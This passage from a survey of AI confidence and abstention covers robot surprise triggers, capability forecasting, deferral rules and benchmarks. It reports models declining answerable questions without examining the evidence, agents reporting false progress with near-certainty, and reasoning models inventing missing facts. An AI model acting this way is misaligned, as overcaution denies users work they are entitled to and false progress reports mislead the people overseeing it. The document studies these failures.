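A surprise prompts new simulations, but these can repeat an old mistake, as they would for the doughnut truck whose model leaves out ambushes. In these experiments, the robot could usually detect what had changed and add it to its model, which in the delivery task was otherwise an exact copy of the simulated world. A robot slowed by a slippery floor that it can't detect would start its new simulations from the right place but with normal grip, so its estimate would be too high.

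A surprising observation doesn't always mean the model is wrong. *Using Surprise Index for Competency Assessment in Autonomous Decision-Making* (2023) describes how hard it is to tell an anomaly from a rare event that a correct model allows for. How much an unnecessary reassessment matters depends on the job. Conlon and colleagues suggest a sensitive trigger for a rover on Mars and a less sensitive one for a robot that delivers food in San Francisco.

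Surprise followed a similar pattern in tests on a real robot, with sandbags as the rough patch and a cardboard box as the obstacle. The team also ran ten demonstrations in which a supervisor could take over. When the box appeared, the robot stopped, the trigger activated, and the robot reported "very bad confidence". The supervisor steered it around the box, and the robot then reported "very good confidence" and finished the drive alone. The supervisor was the paper's first author, so the demonstrations show that the parts work together, but not that the reports would help an ordinary operator.

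### Learning from paid contracts

Language models usually have no simulator of their own work to rerun, so they have to revise their forecasts by reading the text in their context, which may include past results or a record of the work so far. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) tests how well models do this in three experiments.

The first experiment measured forecasts that models made before starting work. Models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families read 1,140 Python programming tasks and estimated their chance of solving each one in a single attempt. The researchers switched off hidden reasoning so that models could not solve a task before making the forecast. Every model overestimated its success rate, but most were better than chance at giving higher estimates to the tasks they could solve. More capable Claude models were less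 overconfident than weaker ones, but the Llama and GPT families showed no such trend.

In the second experiment, a model received nine contracts in a row, each for one programming task, and could accept or decline each one. A correct solution earned the model 1 dollar and a wrong one cost it 1 dollar. Earlier contracts, solutions and results stayed in the model's context, and the instructions described failure on an accepted contract as a sign of overconfidence.

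Half of the contracts were for tasks that all the models had solved in earlier tests, and half for tasks they had all failed. Accepting every contract would therefore earn nothing on average, and so would declining them all. A perfect forecaster would earn 50 cents per contract. The researchers used 512 sequences, one for each possible order of solvable and unsolvable tasks, so a model couldn't gain from a pattern in the order.

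Some models learned from their results. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 accepted about half of the offers, and its profits rose. Other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also earned much more by the ninth contract than on the first. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its forecasts or its choices, and its profit stayed near zero. No model lowered its average forecast to the true rate of 50%, and the AUROC of the more profitable models improved only slightly. Those models earned more mainly because they accepted fewer contracts.

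### Sensible choices that lose money

A model can earn more without getting better at telling solvable tasks from unsolvable ones. Suppose it states 90% confidence on five contracts and 70% on another five. It can solve four of the first group and one of the second.

| Stated confidence | Contracts | Expected profit per contract, if the confidence were right | Actual profit per contract |
|---|---|---|---|
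| 90% | 5 | $0.80 | $0.60 |
| 70% | 5 | $0.40 | −$0.60 |

A contract with a probability of success $p$ is worth $p - (1-p) = 2p - 1$ dollars on average, so a model maximises its expected profit by accepting whenever $p$ is above 50%. By its own estimates, this model should accept all ten contracts, but it makes no profit because its losses on the second group cancel its gains on the first. If it lowered every estimate by 25 percentage points, it would decline the second group and earn 3 dollars, while its AUROC would stay at 0.8.

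Barkan and colleagues checked whether the models' real choices were consistent with their stated probabilities in this way. For each level of past profit, they looked for a cut-off such that the model accepted the contracts above it and declined those below it. A suitable cut-off correctly predicted nearly all of the choices. The cut-offs also showed how much the models disliked losing. If a model is indifferent at a probability $p_T$ when its profit so far is $w$, then

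$$p_T\,u(w+1) + (1-p_T)\,u(w-1) = u(w),$$

where $u$ is the value it places on a given total. Set $u(0) = 0$ and $u(1) = 1$. A cut-off of 80% then gives $u(-1) = -4$, so losing a dollar counts four times as much as gaining one.

All the models were risk-averse. This partly made up for their overconfidence, since a model with inflated estimates does better with a high cut-off for accepting contracts. In the example above, a cut-off of 80% would earn the same 3 dollars as correcting the estimates. Risk aversion can also explain why a small drop in Sonnet 3.5's forecasts led to a large drop in the number of contracts it accepted, since many forecasts may have been just above its cut-off.

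"Rational" has a weak meaning here, because a model that accepts nearly everything will fit a very low cut-off, whatever its reasons. The models also wrote their probability immediately before their decision, so they may have chosen the decision to match it. Still, the consistency suggests that better probabilities would lead to better choices.

### Forecasts after each tool call

The third experiment used 499 multi-step software problems. After each tool call, such as running a command or a test, the model estimated its chance of eventually fixing the problem. It could make up to 70 calls, and it gave a final estimate after submitting its solution.

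Barkan and colleagues expected forecasts to improve as the models learned more about each problem. Only GPT-4o became substantially less overconfident, while every Claude Sonnet model became more overconfident. The last estimate had a significantly higher AUROC than the first in only four of ten model configurations. The Sonnet models' AUROC rose during the early steps and then fell below its starting value. Their confidence rose quickly on problems they would solve, which separated those problems from the rest. On problems they would fail, their confidence rose more slowly but kept rising, so the gap closed. Models that reasoned before each step did no better than the others.

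A model can become less confident during a task without getting better at predicting which runs will succeed. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had one copy of a model work on 100 programming tasks and another copy judge the unfinished work. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 27% of the tasks. Its average forecast of success fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 37% halfway and 17% at three-quarters, but its AUROC also fell, from 0.62 to 0.52, because it became more doubtful about successful and unsuccessful runs alike. GPT-5.2 Codex followed the same pattern, with an AUROC close to chance throughout, while Gemini 3 Pro's AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64. The judge in this study was reading another copy's work and was told to look for signs of confusion, which may be why its confidence fell while the Sonnet models' confidence rose.

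A reasonable forecast made midway can also be a poor predictor of the outcome. *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studied five open models that searched the web to answer difficult questions. The models' stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.60 halfway through a run and 0.85 at the end. Combining stated confidence with signals based on token probabilities did not help.

Their explanation is that these models often abandon one line of search for another. On one set of questions, 87% of runs contained at least one switch, with an average of 8.5 per run. Low confidence in a line of search may be justified, but it predicts little about the outcome if the model is about to drop that line. Confidence tracked the outcome more closely after the last switch, but an agent has no way to identify the last switch when it happens.

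In programming, earlier changes to files limit what a model can do next, and the models switched less often. Confidence was correspondingly more useful halfway through, with an AUROC between 0.66 and 0.78 for the three models tested. For web searches, Li and colleagues found that letting a run finish and restarting it if the final confidence was low gave more correct answers than making the model pause and replan whenever its confidence dropped. Both methods used a similar number of steps.

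### Household tasks with hidden disruptions

The forecasts so far concern only whether the whole task will succeed. A household robot also needs to know what it has already done, because it can't sensibly predict whether it will finish if it wrongly believes half the work is complete. *EmbodiedMonitor* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) covers both.

Eight multimodal models each controlled a simulated person through 100 household tasks, such as cleaning up a stain with a mop and then sitting down. At each step, a model received an image from the person's viewpoint, a text description of the person and the visible objects, and a history of its own actions and reports. It then reported which requirements of the task were currently satisfied, what its last action had changed, and which requirements would be satisfied at the end. It gave a confidence with each report. The models also made a forecast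 before starting and a final assessment afterwards.

The simulator sometimes disrupted a run by making a held object fall, stopping a walk halfway or turning the lights back on. The models got no error message and usually had to notice the change in the next image and description. About half of the 800 runs had at least one such disruption. The evaluation used the true state of the simulated home, so no person or model had to judge which requirements were satisfied.

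All eight models assessed the final outcome more accurately at the end of a task than at the start, although they were still too optimistic. Most began by predicting almost complete success and then lowered their predictions towards the actual result. Judgments of current progress, however, got worse as the tasks went on. In the last third of a run, the models overestimated how much they had completed by 10.6 to 22.0 percentage points.

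The questions change in difficulty during a task. Assessing progress is easier early on, when "nothing is finished yet" is usually the right answer. Later, a model has to check several requirements, including some it met earlier but may no longer meet. Forecasting, by contrast, becomes easier because there is less left to predict. The trends are also a little uncertain because very short runs didn't produce reports for every stage, so the stages cover somewhat different sets of tasks.

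When the models judged their last action, a common mistake was to report progress when nothing relevant had changed. For example, a model that was supposed to eat bread picked up an eggplant and ate it, and reported progress after both actions with at least 96% confidence. Actions on the wrong object accounted for 71% of these false reports for GPT-6 Luna. For GPT-6.1 Terra, the most common problem was an action on the right kind of object that did not meet the task's conditions. GPT-6.1 Sol, which was also one of the tested models, classified the errors.

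The models also missed reversals. In one run, a disruption made the person drop a piece of bread. The model inferred from the empty hand that the person had eaten it, although the bread was visible on the floor and the person was as hungry as before. In another, DeepSeek's model correctly reported progress when it picked up a mop. When the mop fell, the model reported that nothing had changed, and it stated 99% confidence in both reports.

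These mistakes affected the forecasts. When a model kept the same forecast from one step to the next, its confidence in that forecast tended to rise after a report of progress, though by less if the report was false. When a false report coincided with a changed forecast, the predicted share of completed requirements rose by 30.6 points on average, while the accuracy of the forecast fell by 27.3 points. Overall, though, changes of forecast improved accuracy by 36 to 59 points, depending on the model. But the models kept 87.5% of their forecasts from one step to the next, and these were usually forecasts of complete success.

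Confidence still helped to identify which reports were wrong. The AUROC values in the table measure how well confidence separates correct from incorrect reports of the same kind. The last column compares only reports from the same run and averages the results.

| Report during the task | AUROC, all runs together | AUROC, within runs |
|---|---|---|
| Current progress | 0.63 to 0.93 | 0.56 to 0.95 |
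| Effect of the last action | 0.53 to 0.83 | 0.50 to 0.82 |
| Final outcome | 0.72 to 0.81 | 0.70 to 0.87 |

The ranges cover the eight models. GPT-6.1 Terra was the best at rating its reports of current progress and of the last action's effect, and Gemini 3.8 Flash was the worst at both. A robot could use confidence like Terra's to decide when to look again before continuing, but Gemini's confidence in its reports on the last action would be almost useless for this.

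Yang and colleagues also corrected each model's stated confidence by fitting a curve, a method similar to Platt scaling. This reduced calibration error for every model and every kind of report. Gemini's error in reports on the effect of its last action fell from 20.4% to 0.03%, but only because the corrected values were all close to its average accuracy, like System C's constant 60%.

### Training confidence on the eventual outcome

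The models in these studies had not been specifically trained to forecast the result of a long task. Damani and colleagues trained a model's confidence in a single answer, which can be marked right or wrong immediately. One step of a long task, such as a movement of a robot arm, often can't be. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) therefore used the result of the whole attempt to score the confidence at every step.

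The main experiment trained Qwen2.5-7B to do household tasks in a text-based game called ALFWorld. At each step the model wrote an action, followed by its confidence that the attempt would eventually succeed. An attempt ended when the model completed the task or had taken 30 steps. If $Y$ is 1 for a successful attempt and 0 for a failed one, the reward for stating confidence $c$ at any step of that attempt was

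$$r = 1 - (c - Y)^2.$$

The model attempted each task six times, and training compared each attempt's result and confidence reward with the averages across all six. This encouraged both success and accurate forecasts.

Like any Brier score, this reward is highest on average when $c$ equals the true chance of success. Hathidara also added a small bonus, $0.1 \times 4c(1-c)$, to stop the model from stating only 0% or 100%. The bonus moves the best answer. If the true chance is $p$, the average reward is now highest at

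$$c = \frac{p + 0.2}{1.4},$$

so a model that is certain to fail should state 14%, and one that is certain to succeed should state 86%. That is probably why the trained model's average confidence was 16%, when only about 6% of its steps belonged to successful attempts. Two other versions of the training used a different bonus, which rewarded values far from the group's average, and they ended with roughly half as much calibration error.

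In all four versions, training reduced the calibration error from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12. The success rate stayed close to 20%. Much of the improvement in calibration required no foresight, because the untrained model's average confidence was 48% and it could improve simply by stating low numbers everywhere.

### Difficulty, step number and foresight

AUROC can also be high when an agent can tell easy tasks from hard ones but can't foresee which attempts at a given task will succeed. Suppose an agent succeeds in five of six attempts at an easy task and one of six at a hard task. It states 80% confidence throughout the easy task and 20% throughout the hard one. Pooling the attempts gives 36 pairs of a success and a failure. The success has higher confidence in 25 pairs, the two are equal in 10, and the failure has higher confidence in one. Ties count as half, so AUROC is $(25 + 5)/36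 = 0.83$. Within each task, AUROC is only 0.5 because the agent's confidence is the same for every attempt.

The number of steps can have the same effect. Suppose an agent makes two attempts at one task. One succeeds after 10 steps, and the other fails when it reaches the limit of 30. In both, the agent's confidence falls by one point per step, regardless of what happens. Only the failed attempt continues past step 10, so its average confidence is lower. AUROC across all steps is again 0.83, but it again falls to 0.5 in a fair comparison, which here pairs only steps with the same number.

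Elapsed time raised the same problem for the Progress Probes on robots. Hathidara measured the effect directly with a predictor that used only the step number and rated early steps above late ones. On the untrained model's attempts, its AUROC across all steps was 0.82, compared with 0.74 for the model's own confidence. After training with the bonus towards the middle of the scale, the step number still predicted better, scoring 0.84 against 0.80 for the model's confidence. In the first three steps, however, the step number was no better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.50.

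The table shows the results as the comparisons become stricter. The middle column shows a control that received the same training, except that its confidence reports were rewarded only for being in the right format, not for accuracy. The last column shows the version with the bonus towards the middle.

| Ratings compared | Untrained | Format reward only | Confidence reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any tasks, all steps | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
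| Any tasks, first three steps | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| Any tasks, first step only | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| Averages for whole tasks, first three steps | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Same task, first three steps | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.59 |
| Same task and same step number, all steps | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.66 |

Training made confidence more informative early in an attempt, especially at the first step. In a separate test that always took the model's most likely output, the untrained model stated exactly 50% at the first step of all 64 tasks. The trained model could rank tasks to some extent by how likely it was to succeed, before it had received any response to its actions. The improvement disappears when attempts at the same task are compared. The model had a little foresight about individual attempts before training, and there is no clear sign that training added any.

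The evidence on this last point is limited because comparing attempts at the same task requires at least one success and one failure, and only 15 to 20 of the 128 test tasks had both. In the first three steps, the change from the untrained model to the version in the table could be anywhere from a loss of 0.18 to a gain of 0.06.

Recognising difficult tasks helps a person choose which ones to take over. Among the 10% of early steps with the highest confidence, the share that led to success rose from 49% to between 56% and 66%, depending on the version. Recognising difficulty is much less useful for deciding whether to abandon an attempt and restart the same task, because the new attempt would be just as difficult.

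The one apparent gain in foresight was in TextWorld, another text-based game. Among tasks that could be scored both before and after training, AUROC for attempts at the same task rose by 0.27 at the first step and by 0.07 over the first three steps. But averaged over all the tasks that could be scored, AUROC for the first three steps was only 0.51 after training, compared with 0.52 for the control without a confidence reward.

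## When to answer, abstain or hand over

A model that estimates an 80% chance of being right still has to decide whether to answer, and that decision also depends on how serious a mistake would be. Chow's rule, developed for rejecting badly printed characters, takes both the probability and the seriousness into account, and it applies to a language model with almost no change.

### The threshold that follows from the cost of a mistake

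Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses $w$ points, and abstaining earns nothing. If the model's chance of being right is $p$, an answer earns on average

$$p - w(1-p) = (1+w)p - w.$$

Answering beats abstaining only when this is above zero, which means

$$p > \frac{w}{1+w}.$$

The threshold is 50% when a wrong answer loses as many points as a correct answer gains ($w = 1$), 75% when $w = 3$, and 90% when $w = 9$. If abstaining loses $a$ points, for example because a customer leaves without help, the threshold falls to $(w-a)/(1+w)$, which is 50% when $w = 3$ and $a = 1$.

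The rule depends on the true chance of being right, but a model has only an estimate of it. When $w = 3$, the threshold is 75%, so a model that estimates an 80% chance of being right on each of 100 questions answers them all. Its estimates imply a score of $80 - 3 \times 20 = 20$ points. If it gets only 60 right, it earns $60 - 3 \times 40 = -60$, which is worse than abstaining on every question. With $w = 1$, the same overconfidence would do no harm, because 60% and 80% are both above the threshold of 50%. Miscalibration changes the decision only when the estimated and true probabilities fall on opposite sides of the threshold.

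### Handing over to a fallible helper

Deferral gives the case to a person or a stronger model, which can also be wrong and usually costs something. If the helper is right with probability $h$ and charges $c$ points, handing over earns $(1+w)h - w - c$ on average. The system should keep the case, rather than hand it over, when

$$p > h - \frac{c}{1+w}.$$

Handing over also has to earn more than abstaining, so the helper must be good enough to be worth asking at all.

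Suppose software that reads X-rays has $w = 3$ and loses 0.2 points each time it hands an image to a radiologist. Handing over is then worthwhile only if the radiologist is more than 5 percentage points more accurate than the software. On blurred images, the software is right 60% of the time and the radiologist 58%, so those images need retaking. On images with unusual implants, the software is right 80% of the time and the radiologist 97%, so handing them over would raise the average score from 0.2 to 0.68. A rule that handed over every image below 75% confidence would get both cases wrong, because it would send the radiologist the blurred images and keep the ones with implants.

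Learning to defer means training a system to make this comparison case by case, so the training data must include the helper's decisions on the same cases as well as the right answers. Yang and colleagues trained a model to delegate using only its own successes and failures, so the training didn't account for the stronger system's errors or price. Even good records of the helper can mislead, because a radiologist's accuracy on an ordinary mix of patients may not hold for cases that the software found difficult. The charge for handing over a case also rises when a queue forms.

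### Risk and coverage

Often nobody knows the value of $w$ in advance. A risk–coverage curve shows the results of every possible threshold, so the threshold can be chosen later. To draw one, a tester sorts the answers by confidence, accepts them one at a time from the most confident down, and computes the selective risk at each level of coverage. Suppose five answers, from most to least confident, are right, right, wrong, right and wrong. The selective risk is zero at 40% coverage, 33% at 60%, 25% at 80% and 40% at 100%. The area under the curve summarises it in one number, and a smaller area is better.

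Chow's threshold applies to the least certain answer the system gives, not to the average answer. With $w = 3$ and calibrated confidence, that answer should have a 25% chance of being wrong, so the selective risk will normally be well below 25%. A company that lowered its threshold until a quarter of all answers were wrong would give many answers that lose points on average. Setting a threshold that guarantees a particular risk on new cases requires further statistical assumptions.

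Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, show why comparisons need the whole risk-coverage curve. Imagine one model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, and another that answers 80% and gets 90% right. The first gives wrong answers to only 0.05% of all questions, compared with 8% for the second, but it also gives far fewer right ones. These figures don't show which model is better at choosing what to answer. A fair test compares their risks at the same coverage, because the second model might also reach 99% if it answered only the 5% of questions it was most confident about.

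### Filtering answers or training the model to abstain

A developer can filter a model's answers without changing the model, or train the model to say "I don't know". The filter can be a fixed cut-off on an existing confidence signal, or a second component that learns which answers to reject from examples marked right or wrong.

Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, tried both a basic filter and a learned one with Qwen3-14B. They scored answers by a version of Chow's rule with thresholds of 65% and 85%. The basic filter used P(True), recalibrated on 500 questions. The learned filter was a copy of the model with a small set of added weights, trained on 8,000 of the original model's answers, each marked right or wrong.

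On trivia questions, Terven and colleagues' learned filter raised the average share of questions answered from 20.2% to 30.9% and cut the share of those answers that were wrong from 23.0% to 14.5%. It improved both because it was better at telling right answers from wrong ones. They had trained and calibrated the filter only on trivia. On NQ-Open, a different set of factual questions, it still beat the basic filter but lost points overall, so refusing every question would have scored higher. They also tried training the answering model by reinforcement learning, but this gave no consistent gain, though each run used only 504 questions.

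Other teams have had more success with such training. TruthRL, one of the better methods, rewards a model with +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, and usually 0 for an abstention. Zhang and colleagues asked where its advantage over filtering comes from. At coverage $c$, they split the selective risk into parts:

$$r(c) = \frac{r_0}{c} - G_{\text{ans}} - \frac{1-c}{c}\,G_{\text{dis}}.$$

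Here $r_0$ is the original model's error rate when it answers everything. $G_{\text{dis}}$ is the share of withheld questions that the original model would have got wrong. $G_{\text{ans}}$ is the net number of answers that training corrected, as a share of the answers given.

For example, suppose a model gets 50 of 100 questions wrong, and a filter withholds 40 answers, of which 32 are wrong. That leaves 18 errors in 60 answers, a risk of 30%. If training had also corrected six more of those 60 answers than it spoiled, the risk would be 12 in 60, or 20%, even though the filter was no better at selecting which answers to withhold.

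Zhang and colleagues found something similar across three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and three sets of factual questions. When they filtered answers by average token probability, 59% of the withheld answers were wrong, compared with 84% for TruthRL. Filtering by semantic entropy raised this to 85%, so TruthRL no longer had an advantage in choosing what to withhold. TruthRL still had the lower overall risk because its training had also improved its answers.

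They then trained the models only to answer correctly and filtered the results with a probe. At matched coverage, the average risk was 1.5 percentage points lower than TruthRL's, and 8.1 and 9.4 points lower than that of two other abstention methods. The lead over TruthRL came entirely from Qwen3-8B, the one reasoning model. On the other two, TruthRL was ahead by 0.3 points on average. The result shows that much of the apparent benefit of abstention training is ordinary improvement in accuracy, but not that the training is useless. Whether this holds for larger models or for tasks that involve tools is still open.

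Another practical advantage of a filter is that its user can move the threshold. With TruthRL's rewards, a reward of $a$ for abstaining should produce a threshold of $(1+a)/2$, so rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5 should have produced thresholds of 25%, 50% and 75%, and very different coverage. But in eight of nine comparisons, coverage varied by less than 5 points. In the ninth, Llama 3.1 answered 38% of the questions when abstaining was penalised and 46% when it was rewarded, the opposite of the expected change.

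### Why test scores reward guessing

Most tests of language models give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. Under Chow's rule, this scoring means $w = 0$ and a threshold of zero, so a model should never abstain. For example, a random guess at a stranger's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point, while "I don't know" always scores 0.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that a main reason models state falsehoods with confidence is that developers choose and tune them using tests that give no credit for admitting ignorance. A model first learns to imitate text, and some facts appear too rarely for it to learn them. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect the model to be wrong about at least 20% of birthdays. Later training could teach the model to admit when it doesn't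 know, but these tests don't reward that. Of the ten popular tests they examined, nine marked answers only as right or wrong, and the tenth, WildBench, allowed some credit for expressing uncertainty.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* proposes adding the threshold to the question, by telling the model to answer only if it is more than $t$ confident because mistakes carry a penalty of $t/(1-t)$. This is Chow's rule solved for the penalty $w$. (The paper gives a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 75%, but its formula gives 3.) Without a stated threshold, whether a cautious or a bold model scores higher can depend on a penalty that the instructions leave out. The paper also argues that a few extra tests of uncertainty will not be enough if the main scoreboards keep rewarding lucky guesses.

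Mathematically, guessing maximises such scores. The evidence that they also cause models to guess is good but incomplete. In experiments by Damani and colleagues, training with the ordinary right-or-wrong reward produced a model whose confidence carried no information about whether its answers were right. But the different rewards in TruthRL had only a small effect, which shows that penalising mistakes is not enough by itself. A model also has to be able to tell which of its answers are doubtful.

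Developers ask their models to be honest about uncertainty without specifying how heavily to weigh mistakes. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, lists expressing uncertainty among the ways to reduce the impact of errors (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) report an update of 18 August 2026 that clarifies how models should treat false or unsupported premises and adds a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) gives models' limited self-knowledge as one reason they can be unsafe or insufficiently beneficial. Its list of honesty properties, quoted in thezvi's *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, includes "calibrated".

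In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), the published version of their argument, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues object that OpenAI's guidance only ranks the outcomes, putting a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one. That ranking holds for every $w$ above zero, so it is compatible with any threshold between 0 and 100%. Two models could both follow it perfectly while one answers nearly every question and the other almost none.

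### Questions that nobody could answer

Suppose someone asks a chatbot how much prednisone to give a dog prescribed 5 mg per kilogram. Nobody can answer without the dog's weight, but asking the owner for it would solve the problem. Handing the question to a stronger model might help if the chatbot merely didn't know the answer, but it would not help here. Test formats can blur this distinction. *Abstain-R1* (2026) notes that a multiple-choice question with "I don't know" among its options always has a correct option, even if the question itself is unanswerable, and therefore removes that option before testing whether models recognise such questions.

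The dog example comes from *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), which tested 20 models on more than 35,000 questions from 20 datasets. The questions that call for abstention have no known answer, rest on a false premise, concern events after the model's training, depend on personal opinion, or leave out necessary facts or the asker's intention. The main score was the share of these questions on which a model abstained. Pointing out the problem or expressing doubt counted as abstaining. Another language model judged the responses and agreed with human labels 88% of the time, so small differences between models mean little.

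Abstention scores ranged from nearly perfect on one dataset to nearly zero on another, a set of medical questions. Model size hardly mattered, and Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters had almost the same average score. Kirichenko and colleagues could compare two reasoning models with the versions that existed before training for step-by-step reasoning. That training made abstention worse by 24% on average, even on maths and science questions. The reasoning models often wrote that something was missing, then made up the missing fact and gave a definite answer. A system prompt describing when to abstain helped models with and without reasoning training.

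The models in that study, such as GPT-4o and o1, are now old, but later scores exist for parts of the benchmark. In *AbstentionOPSD*, Li and Gu (2026) tested Qwen3 models on 744 questions, some from AbstentionBench and some maths problems with a missing premise. Their results suggest that the models could already detect many unanswerable questions but failed to act on this.

The training used a single problem about the price of a payphone call that omitted the initial rate. One copy of the model received two extra sentences telling it to answer if the question was answerable and otherwise abstain. A second copy, without those sentences, learned to match the first copy's word probabilities. The training took ten updates and used no correct answers. The table shows the results for the 4-billion-parameter model.

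| Version of Qwen3-4B | Answerable questions right | Answerable questions declined | Unanswerable questions declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90.6% | 0.0% | 47.0% |
| With the two sentences in the prompt | 90.3% | 0.6% | 74.8% |
| Trained on 1,120 problems | 90.0% | 0.9% | 76.7% |
| Trained on the payphone problem | 87.1% | 3.2% | 86.1% |

When Li and Gu trained the model on the payphone problem with the missing rate restored, it declined only 45.8% of unanswerable questions. The effect therefore came from the missing fact, not from the extra practice.

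More than half of the test questions were unanswerable, which makes the last row look better than it would with fewer such questions. If all other failures count as wrong answers and $w = 3$, the payphone training raises the score only when more than about 4% of a user's questions are unanswerable. Below that, the right answers it loses on ordinary questions outweigh the mistakes it prevents.

### Abstention that depends on the form of the question

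In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave three small commercial models 1,000 logic problems, each with a statement to classify as true or false. Adding "Unknown" as a third option lowered average accuracy by 19.8 percentage points, and the models chose it 34.5% of the time although it was never correct. Replacing "Unknown" with "Triangular" or "Cerulean" had almost the same effect. One model wrote that it would use "Cerulean" as a placeholder for uncertainty.

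Ling and colleagues then removed the extra option and asked the declined questions again. The models got about 66% right, where guessing would give 50%. When asked why they had abstained, the models' answers attributed it to the problem rather than their own ability at least 94.6% of the time, treating questions they had failed to work out as unanswerable.

Whether the abstentions were mistaken depends on $w$. With $w = 1$ they were, since 66% is above the threshold. With $w = 3$, a model that is right 66% of the time should abstain. The abstentions also carried some information, because 66% is below the models' accuracy of about 79% on the full set. In logic, a statement may be neither provable nor refutable from the given facts, so when a prompt removes the third option and allows only "true" or "false", the model can infer that one of them follows. The random words are harder to explain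 this way, and they are good evidence that the models had learned a habit of using any spare option to abstain.

The effect has limits. It was small on ordinary four-option multiple-choice questions and much weaker in larger Gemma models than in smaller ones. A newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, also used an extra option sensibly in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026), which gave AI agents science tasks based on supplied data. It never chose "The provided data are insufficient to determine the answer" when the data were present, and chose it in 59% of runs when they were missing. Without the data, it still gave the expected answer in 37% of runs.

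Current models differ widely in how often they abstain. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) gave eight of them questions about Arctic science, first with the right answer among the options and then with a wrong one in its place. With the right answer available, ChatGPT 5.6 Terra never abstained, the Claude models abstained on 36 to 49% of questions, and ChatGPT Astra on 63%. Removing the right answer raised these rates by only 1.5 to 11.1 percentage points, and the rise was statistically clear for just two models. The rise may be small partly because some questions are so hard that a model can't recognise the right answer even when it is there. Difficulty can't explain why two models from one company abstained on 0% and 63% of the same questions, so most of the difference between models must come from how they were trained to respond to doubt.

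The 63% figure also shows that the incentive to guess doesn't alone determine how a finished model behaves. Some developers now seem to have pushed their models strongly toward abstaining.

### When caution costs too much

*EarthRecord* (2026) tested AI agents on questions about changes in land, using four decades of satellite images. Most models correctly declined the questions that lacked enough evidence. Three recent OpenAI models also declined many questions that had an answer. The table covers 41 questions that required the agent to recognise something on a map, and its scores are calculated from the published percentages.

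| Model | Runs declined | Right when it answered | Points per 100 runs, $w = 1$ | Points per 100 runs, $w = 3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 46.3% | 92.4% | 46 | 37 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.5% | 98.0% | 40 | 38 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 66.7% | 85.4% | 24 | 14 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 8.1% | 77.9% | 51 | 11 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 8.9% | 75.9% | 47 | 3 |

If the penalty for a mistake equals the reward for a right answer, GPT-6 Sol's policy of answering readily is best. If the penalty is three times the reward, GPT-6 Astra ranks first, and its tendency to abstain looks reasonable. GPT-6.1 Terra's tendency to abstain doesn't look reasonable under either penalty, because it declined more often than GPT-6.1 Sol and was still wrong more often when it answered.

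Even Astra's way of abstaining is a problem. On the wider set of recognition questions, the three cautious models usually gave up after two or three tool calls, mostly without opening an image. When they answered, they typically made five to ten calls. A low chance of success before looking at the evidence is a reason to look, if looking takes little effort. Astra declined 25 recognition questions every time, and Claude Opus 5.5 answered 12 of them correctly every time, so at least 12 were answerable.

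Extra caution can remove many good answers along with the bad ones. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on questions about images. Working alone, the model identified 53% of the unanswerable questions in one test set and got 66% of the answerable ones right. A team of agents running on the same model identified 91% of the unanswerable questions but got only 46% of the answerable ones right.

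These losses may fall mainly on one group of users. For example, a system might answer health questions in two languages, with four-fifths of the questions in the first. Among answers with a stated confidence of 80%, it is right 85% of the time in the first language and 60% in the second. Overall it is right 80% of the time, so a test that pools the languages would show perfect calibration. With $w = 3$, speakers of the first language gain an average of 0.4 points from each of these answers, while speakers of the second lose 0.6.

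Calibrating the two languages separately would stop the losses, but the system would then decline to answer any of these questions in the second language. Its speakers would get no answer instead of a wrong one, or would wait longer if the system defers to a person. If that person reads the second language poorly, $h$ is lower too, and deferring may not be worthwhile. Only improving the system's accuracy in the second language would help without taking something away.

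Answering too readily can also harm particular groups. AbstentionBench includes the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, a dataset with some questions about people that the given facts don't settle. A model that answers these anyway may be relying on a stereotype. To find either kind of harm, testers have to compute coverage and selective risk separately for each group, since both can look good on average across all users but be poor for a minority.

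## How robots plan, share control and stop

A robot can't always respond to low confidence by doing nothing, as a chatbot can, because it may have a wall ahead or traffic behind it. Its options depend on when its confidence drops. Before setting out, it can choose a route that avoids the places where it tends to fail. On the way, it can have a person approve a move, watch it or take over. If the task is already going wrong, it can try to recover, or stop and start again.

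### Routes that avoid likely failures

In *Competence-Aware Path Planning via Introspective Perception*, Rabiee, Basich and colleagues give a wheeled robot a map of places joined by links. Each link has an expected travel time and a probability for each kind of failure. A catastrophic failure, such as a collision, ends the task whether or not a person helps. The robot can continue after a non-catastrophic failure, such as stopping for an obstacle that isn't there, once it gets help. Each kind of failure has its own recovery penalty, and the planner looks for the route with the lowest expected total of travel time and penalties.

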